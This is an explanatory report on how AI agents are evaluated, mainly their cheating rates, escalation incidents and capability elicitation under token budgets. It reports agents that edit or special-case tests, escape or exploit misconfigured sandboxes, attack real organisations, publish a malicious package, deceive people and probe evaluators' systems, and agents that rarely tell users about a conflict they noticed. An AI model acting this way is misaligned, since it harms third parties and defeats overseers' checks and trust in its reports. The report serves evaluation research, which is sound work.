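Some testers can calculate how often agents cheat because they build situations in which an agent can cheat and record whether it does. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published such rates for 25 scenarios in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. At the high end of the range, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

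Even the lowest of these rates matters in practice. Gray Swan notes that agents get such chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that gets a hundred a day and cheats on 0.8% of them would cheat on most days.

The rate also depends on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11%, nearly three times its Gray Swan figure. That was still the best score on the benchmark, and the runner-up had 39%, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported. Both benchmarks can rank models on their own scenarios, but a buyer can't use either to learn how often Opus 5.5 will cheat on their company's work.

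AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as any action that is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed cases. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that training methods matter a good deal, so forecasters can't simply extrapolate a cheating rate from a model's capability.

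| Source | Period | Count | Runs | Conditions | How the cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | 122 | Internet open on purpose; classifiers off | Security alert, then a review of all runs |
| Anthropic, first review | Incidents from April 2026 | 3 intrusions in 6 runs | 141,006 | Internet open by mistake in the affected tests; product safeguards off | Search after OpenAI's disclosure |
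| Anthropic, wider scan | Incidents from January 2026 | 4 intrusions in 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | Also covers training and many non-hacking tests | Automated scan in two stages |
| OpenAI, tests by Irregular | Reported July 2026 | 1 break-in described | Not given | Internet open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI |
| OpenAI's own cases, as told by Forlini | January–October 2026 | 19 reports | Unknown | Mixed | OpenAI, often months later |
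| METR | Collection began for a February–March 2026 report | 44 incidents | Unknown | Real use and capability tests; no tests designed to elicit misbehaviour | METR's reviews, public documents, two companies |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | October 2025–March 2026 | 698 incidents | 183,420 posted transcripts | Ordinary use | Keyword search and scoring |
| Gray Swan, as told by TechRadar and iAfrica | December 2026 | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of cases, by model | 25 scenarios | Scenarios with a way to cheat | Direct measurement |

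The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some cases twice. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions in AISI's test appear in both AISI's report and OpenAI's.

### Why 8% and 0.004% can both be right

AISI's ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% because there were so few runs. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is 0.004%, with an interval of roughly 0.002% to 0.009%. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Chance can't explain the gap, since the ratio is still above 400 with the bottom of AISI's interval and the top of Anthropic's.

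The two rates probably differ mainly because every one of AISI's runs had an open internet connection, while Anthropic counted all runs in which Claude *could* have obtained one. In most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the environment has no connection. If, for illustration, the connection was open in one of every thousand runs Anthropic reviewed, the six runs would have come from about 141, a rate of 4.3%, which falls within AISI's interval.

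Anthropic's wider scan shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably gave the agent no opportunity to attack anyone, and not because the models had become safer.

AISI's denominator is biased in the opposite direction. Its 122 runs come from an evaluation that it examined because an alarm went off. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and each evaluation without any would lower the overall rate. Later agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent and the interval of 4% to 14% is somewhat too narrow.

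The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted only intrusions that succeeded, while AISI counted all actions outside the scope of the test, including failed ones. The most serious attempts in AISI's test failed, so its count would have been much smaller under Anthropic's definition. With AISI's definition, Anthropic might also have counted runs in which Claude probed real systems without success.

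Model mix matters too, because Mythos 5 did over a third of AISI's runs and accounts for nearly all the escalations. Neither 8% nor 0.004% is therefore a general rate at which agents escalate. For someone planning a hacking test with open internet access and a model like Mythos 5, AISI's 21% (nine of 43 runs) is the closest precedent, though the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic's figure is more reassuring for someone whose sandbox is sealed, but they have to establish that it is, since Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed theirs were.

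### Whose failure it was

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts instructed Claude to capture a flag, stated that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. On this view, Claude followed its instructions in an environment that people had set up wrongly. The newest of the three models also stopped when it realised that its target was real.

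The same report contained evidence against that reading. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it was attacking was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation and published it.

Anthropic's position changed over the following weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, attributed the incidents to operational security failures and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When researchers re-ran the model that had stopped from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so its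 stopping may have been luck.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a five-level warning scale for loss of control over AI. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed this year's incidents at Level 2, citing deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Anthropic still maintains that its models pursued only the exercise they were given, did not coordinate, and did not try to evade oversight. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

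That last claim is very likely true, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the product set out at the start of this report, a configuration mistake raises the chance that a run contains an out-of-scope route, while the model's dispositions set the chance that the agent takes it. Closing Irregular's connection removes the route from Irregular's tests, but an agent that is willing to attack a real company will still be willing to do so in any other network with an opening. AISI's case supports this, because its internet connection was intentional and Mythos 5 still targeted real people. Anthropic's revised view fits the evidence better than its first one.

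News coverage tends to call all these cases escapes, which hides differences that matter for prediction.

| Case | How the agent got outside | What nobody requested |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, July 2026 | It broke through the isolation | The escape and the attack on Hugging Face |
| Irregular's tests of Claude and OpenAI models | People had left the connection open by mistake | Attacks on real organisations |
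| AISI, July 2026 | AISI had provided the connection | Deceiving and targeting real people |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A tester asked it to escape | Publishing details of the escape |

The Mythos Preview case is the easiest to misread. The tester asked for the escape, so it is evidence of capability. Only the publication, which the model added on its own, is evidence of propensity, and a list that files the case under "sandbox escape" leaves it out.

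Sandbox breakouts seem to be rarer than mistakes by the people running the tests. In August, Anthropic scanned recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no run in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to an external compromise. A tester with limited time should probably check the configuration before worrying about unknown flaws in the sandbox software.

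### Where laboratory scenarios have predicted too much

Evaluations can also over-predict what agents do. The most alarming behaviour in laboratory scenarios often involves an agent seeking power, guarding its goals or resisting its developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment when it judged what the agents might attempt.

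Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise why such demonstrations can mislead. A scenario may be too simple to resemble real use, or its wording may encourage unethical behaviour, so the model may be playing the part of an evil AI. The experiment then shows that the model can scheme when pushed, but not whether it tends to.

After the July incidents, Anthropic's researchers simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package, and found the model willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In AISI's test on the real internet, 21% of the same model's runs contained any unsanctioned action at all. The tasks and definitions differ too much to conclude that the 80% figure was wrong, but a forecast of AISI's result based on it would have been far too high. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the simulated rate was about 30%. Those models acted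 only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figure to the real world.

In the other example, Anthropic deliberately made an Opus-class model worse by training it on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. When placed in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated third parties. Anthropic's released models did nothing on that scale in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence of how training can produce such behaviour, but a poor guide to how the released models behave.

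Still, a prediction that looks excessive now may come true later. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several behaviours in ordinary use that researchers had previously reported only from experiments, though none of the incidents was catastrophic. AISI described the deception it saw in July as a kind that had until recently been "largely theoretical". A tester who dismissed laboratory deception as an artefact in 2025 would have been proved wrong a year later. The absence of long-term power-seeking in the record is evidence against predicting it, but the record covers only a few years and the models are changing quickly.

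### What goes unreported and what gets extra attention

Developers hold most of the evidence and decide how much of it to release. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, but these reports need not become public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

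The public learned of the wiki case through other people's reporting. OpenAI said afterwards that it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it refused to answer.

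Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and victims often don't notice them either. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusions. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

Other factors inflate the record. Journalists and users share striking behavior, so an agent that deceives a stranger gets more coverage than one that stops and asks. The same event can also appear in several collections, and screenshots, unlike shared links, can be faked.

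The number of known incidents also rises when people start looking for them. Anthropic found its incidents in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, and has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The monitoring will tend to uncover more cases and the block will tend to prevent some, so a later total could not show on its own whether the models had become better behaved.

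## Measuring what the agent can do: compute budgets, tools and saturated tests

If an agent completes a task, that shows it can do the task, unless it cheated or saw the answer in training. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, as METR found with the o1 models, so a capability score is a lower bound. Testers who treat the score as the agent's limit will under-predict what the same agent does later with more time or a better harness.

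Testing an agent with too few tokens can greatly underestimate its success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A forecast that used the 5% as the chance that an attempted escalation succeeds would be six times too low, even if every other factor were right.

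*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a function of the model, the protocol for spending compute, the tasks, the information the model gets, the environment, the harness and the budget. Only the first is a property of the model, so testers have to vary the others to learn how close a score is to the best the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it includes giving the agent more compute, better tools and prompts, more attempts or further training. The budget is the easiest factor to vary.

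### What AISI found when it raised the budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises a 2026 study of test-time compute, the processing an agent may use on a task. Most evaluations cap it at a fixed number of tokens and report one score. AISI's researchers set the cap far higher and recorded how the success rate changed as the token budget increased.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with the harness telling it whether its answers were correct, and five times without that feedback. In both conditions, the model could keep submitting answers. When a run outgrew the model's context window, the harness replaced the older part with a summary.

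| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens per run) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
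| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. For the two software benchmarks, the table shows the gain from raising compute beyond the top of the usual range. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A tester who used 1 million tokens would have missed most of that gain.

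For hacking, AISI used data it had already collected from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. All ten models were still improving at 50 million, so even that budget did not show the most they could do.

HealthBench is the exception, since all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, and does little where feedback is weak. But McFadyen and colleagues found that HealthBench results improved by about 14 points, on a pass/fail version of the score, when models could submit several answers and the best one counted. The plateau therefore applies to a single long attempt, though a patient given several answers would still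 have to know which to trust. In hacking and coding, a wrong answer usually fails visibly, so the HealthBench plateau shouldn't much reassure people evaluating agents.

The budget also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. For the best recent models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

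The second result is probably more reliable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite is 12 hours and only six tasks are eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. The direction is not in doubt, but the true figure could be well above or below 14 hours.

Extrapolating from low-budget scores also makes forecasts place future capabilities too late. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, and a trend 60% steeper would shorten that to about 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from extra compute, so a low budget underestimates them by more than it does older models.

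### Why a fixed budget fails the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time skilled humans need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If the tokens a task needs grow as its length to the power b, a task twice as long needs twice the tokens when b is 1 and about 1.6 times as many when b is 0.7. A token cap therefore limits how long a task the agent can complete. Suppose an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens and b is 1. A budget of 2.5 million then covers tasks of up to an hour and a quarter, and a budget of 50 million covers tasks of up to 25 hours. With the smaller budget, the agent fails every task longer than an hour and a quarter, whatever its ability, so its results look like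 those of an agent that can't do long tasks.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI had not yet published the paper behind the power law when it reported this result, and the rule has limits. In AISI's example, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These increases are too steep for the exponents it gives, since even with b at 1, an hour-long task should take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. It would be unwise to set a budget from these figures.

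*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found only a modest link between expert ratings of difficulty and the tokens agents used on coding tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI compared tasks over a much wider range of lengths and counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. Testers can use the power law to spot a budget that is far too small for a class of tasks, but it predicts poorly how many tokens any single task will need.

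Older data on how many tokens agents need for long tasks may be going out of date. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so newer models can evidently do some long tasks with far fewer tokens than the older data suggests.

### Finding where the curve flattens

Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of runs by giving every run a high cap, recording the number of tokens at which it first succeeds, and calculating the success rate at each lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending security agents, used this design and kept the agents unaware of their token budgets. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may work more slowly than one that knows it has 2 million, which would make the measured success rates at low caps too low.

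The next step is to measure the slope at the right-hand end. McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope of the score curve is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and growth counts as weak when the slope is below 1. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10. The curve is still rising, so the tester should raise the cap. If money runs out before the curve flattens, the tester should report the score as a floor, in this case "at least 43% at 50 million tokens, still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase."

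The slope is noisy when the test is small. AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts each give 355 runs per model. One extra success in the second half of the budget produces a slope of 0.9, and two produce 1.9, so whether a curve counts as flat can depend on a single run. If an important conclusion depends on the curve ending flat, it is worth adding attempts or doubling the budget once more.

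Curves can also flatten because of a limit on turns, a timeout or a harness that handles long histories badly. Recording how every run ended helps testers find the cause. In the TerminalBench runs without feedback, 34% ended because the tokens ran out. On FrontierMath, 94% ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. More tokens might have helped some of the TerminalBench runs, but the FrontierMath runs probably needed a different prompt or a fresh start. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents a target of 100 million tokens per task and resumed the same session when one stopped early. Testers can do the same to find out whether an agent that gave up could have made more progress.

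The cost is manageable for one model. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000. But each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate on AISI's hacking tasks, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

Irregular, which worked with AISI on the earlier study, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible estimate of what an attacker with limited money would spend. A tester who wants to find the most an agent can do should test larger budgets, since a government or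 a large criminal group could spend more.

Researchers are also trying to predict how agents would perform with large compute budgets from runs with smaller ones. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets out a method that lets only some tasks run longer and uses them to put statistical bounds on how long an agent would need for the others. AISI lists this kind of forecasting as an open question. Until someone answers it, reports should treat extrapolated scores as forecasts and list them in a separate column from measured scores.

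Long runs also need tighter isolation, because before the Hugging Face attack, agents used the forbidden message board more when their reasoning effort was higher.

### Tools, prompts, attempts and further training

In 2024 METR published guidelines for eliciting an agent's abilities, as part of a collection it labelled a "beta". It described the recommendations as reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. Their main idea, which still holds up well, is that testers should do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures. Some are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Trade-offs, where a fix helps on one task and hurts on another, fall in between.

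Testers correct spurious failures wherever they find them, including in the final test. They try to reduce real failures using a separate set of practice tasks, and any that remain in the final test count against the agent. Without the separate set, testers would fit the harness to the test questions and overstate what the agent can do elsewhere. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one.

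No single document seems to have replaced these guidelines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its practice in 2026, which is to choose a harness on a small practice set, fix spurious failures, run each task in a larger test set six times, and check the results for reward hacking and for runs that had too few tokens. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist covering baselines, pilot studies, the detection of glaring failures and the reporting of negative results. AISI's later work on compute adds the curve of performance against compute. Together, these documents keep METR's distinction between kinds of failure and give more attention to budgets and cheating than the early guidelines did.

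The harness can matter more than the token budget. In tests of *AgentXploit* (2026), a system for finding security flaws in AI agents, OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded on 38.4% of tasks at its default budget and 45.8% with four times the tokens. AgentXploit reached 59.3% at that higher cap, though its developers ran the comparison and had an incentive to tune their own system. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR found no significant difference when it tried Anthropic's commercial harness, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.5. A harness built for the task seems to help more than switching between good general harnesses. Building one takes engineering time, so a reasonable minimum is to test both the harness users will have and one adapted to the task, and to report the better score.

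Prompts are the easiest thing to change. METR suggested telling the agent how many tokens it has left and reminding it to check its answer, which prevents careless early submissions. An agent that knows its budget plans around it, so testers who follow this advice can't plot performance against budget from a single set of runs and need separate runs at each budget.

An evaluation should give the agent as many attempts as a real user or attacker could make. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%. But real attempts aren't independent. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries make much difference only on the mixed third.

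Testers with a fixed number of tokens must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models gained least from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. For long agent tasks, one long run is therefore the better use of a limited budget, with repeats added to measure reliability.

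Telling the agent whether its answer was right can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit repeatedly added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is fair when the real task also provides it, such as when an attack either works or fails. It would overstate the agent's ability on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Further training is the most expensive step, and outside testers often can't do it because they lack access to the model's internals. METR recommended at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, because someone who steals a model, or works at the company that made it, could train it further. This training also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails particular tests. (A model may also hold back deliberately, which the section on evaluation awareness covers.) But training away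 refusals changes how the agent tends to behave, so testers should not measure propensity on the retrained version.

AISI says that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Testers also have to watch for new versions of the same model, because a score from an early version may be out of date by the release. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network.

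### Why progress can look sudden

If an agent must get all 30 steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each, its chance of finishing is the per-step chance raised to the 30th power.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 30 | Average steps completed before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 8.6 |
| 97% | 40% | 19.4 |
| 99% | 74% | 25.8 |

If a tester records only whether the agent finished, a drop from 10 mistakes per 100 steps to 1 looks like a jump from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning, since an agent that gets through 8.6 steps is clearly making progress even if it almost never finishes. AISI scores The Last Ones by how many of its 32 steps an agent completes.

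Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each step can recognise a failure and try once more, its success rate per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%. Its chance of finishing a 30-step task rises from 4% to 74%, for about 10% more work. This is probably part of why compute helps so much in hacking and coding, where failures are easy to recognise. It also means that better checking alone could produce a sudden jump in the completion rate.

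The example fits what testers have observed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and that they used fewer tokens on only some benchmarks.

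Researchers had already debated the same question about large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

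Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. When they scored arithmetic answers by their closeness to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

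In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues later found that on some tasks ability appeared only after a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and that the jump persisted with smoother measures. The choice of measure therefore explains many jumps, but probably not all.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case for recording partial progress in agent evaluations. Their argument is less reassuring about harm. Most of the damage from an attack on a company's network comes when the last steps succeed, so a sudden rise in completed attacks means a sudden rise in harm, even if the agent improved smoothly. A smooth measure also helps only if the testers chose it before the jump.

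Time horizons can mislead in a similar way, because equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a time horizon rises quickly from 2 to 30 minutes, that may not mean models have begun to improve faster.

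### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when agents solve nearly all of it. It can show that an agent has a capability but not that it lacks one, because there are too few failures to show where the agent's limit is. For example, METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed 50% of the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If an agent solved every task, a horizon of a week and a horizon of a year would fit the results about equally well.

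METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks it described the new suite as "nearly saturated". Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI found that without a 2.5-million-token cap, success rates on its hacking suite are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon, so it keeps the cap partly to produce some failures. The cap is a sound way to compare models over time, but it makes the resulting score useless as evidence that a model can't do something.

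Harder tasks help for a while. Early in 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to write software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

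Tests of judgement can therefore still find limits, but a person has to grade them, which is slow, and the grades can be disputed. They also provide little evidence about hacking ability, because agents can check their own work when hacking and already pass nearly all the existing tests. A tester who has only a saturated hacking test should assume that an attempt to leave the sandbox may well succeed. The forecast then has to depend on how often the agent tries and whether anyone stops it.

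## Measuring what the agent chooses to do when nobody asks it to

A capability test reveals little about how often an agent will try something on its own, because the testers give it the goal and push it to reach it. An agent's skill is also a poor guide to its willingness. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models coding problems that no honest solution could pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 by cheating, compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, and 2 of 60 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest. By contrast, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that more capable models generally cheated more.

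A test can also come out clean because no run contained an out-of-scope route, even if the agent would have taken one. Zhong and colleagues showed something similar with coding agents. When agents could read the tests that would check their code, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. When the researchers hid the tests, the models' successful cheating nearly disappeared. Evaluators who report a clean result should therefore also report how many runs contained a route and in how many of those the agent came across it.

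### Tasks that cannot be solved as set

Zhong and colleagues made coding tasks impossible to pass without cheating by altering the tests to contradict the written description. They used two collections of tasks, one of short puzzles and one of repairs to real software projects. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a test might require 5 when the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both. The instructions give the description priority, so any run that passes has cheated, and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, which is called special-casing.

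Researchers have since used the method on newer models. Ghosh reused the puzzles. Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. For example, one task asked for a palindrome checker that ignored punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

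| Model | Ghosh: cheated on one-off puzzles | Ozer and Nti: cheated on small Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3%) | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 103 of 120 (86%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 83 of 120 (69%) |
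| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 120 of 120 (100%) |

Gray Swan's rates cover newer models, but on scenarios of its own.

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of Ghosh's one-off puzzles and on none of Ozer and Nti's tasks. Chance can't explain the difference, because a result of 0 in 120 makes a true rate above about 3% unlikely. The studies used different problems and different instructions. Ghosh allowed agents to edit the tests, while Ozer and Nti did not. Neither study shows which difference mattered, and reading only one of them would give a badly wrong idea of how often the model cheats.

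Impossible tasks need checking because some are impossible for the wrong reason. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which also used the software-repair tasks, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken. Some would not compile, for instance. An agent may fail such a task even if it is willing to cheat, and so look more honest than it is. Zhong and colleagues had already run the known correct solution and an empty one against each altered repair task and discarded any task that either could pass. The solvable versions used for comparison need the same care. Ghosh found one whose test contradicted its description, and agents wrote code to fit the faulty test.

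The main doubt about the method is whether an agent that games a coding test would also attack a stranger's server. Failing to solve a task does seem to trigger both. Posts about the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks dominated the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. AISI reports that when a configuration mistake made one of its hacking tasks impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

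An agent in a coding task may reasonably think that its user wants the tests to pass. Ozer and Nti first told their agents that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence saying that the description took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, cheating disappeared in all 280 runs, including those of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had previously cheated every time. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have been a way of settling contradictory instructions. However, in 97% of the runs with cheating, the agents' reasoning showed that they had noticed the conflict, so they had not innocently misread the task. Only 30% of their reports explained the conflict clearly to the user.

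Impossible coding tasks are best treated as a cheap measure of what a model does when it is blocked, not as a forecast of break-ins. Ozer and Nti's first 600 runs cost about $14. A tester worried about break-ins can apply the same idea to a hacking task in a sealed environment, by repairing the flaw the agent is supposed to exploit and leaving a harmless decoy outside the permitted scope.

### Choices that raise or lower the rate

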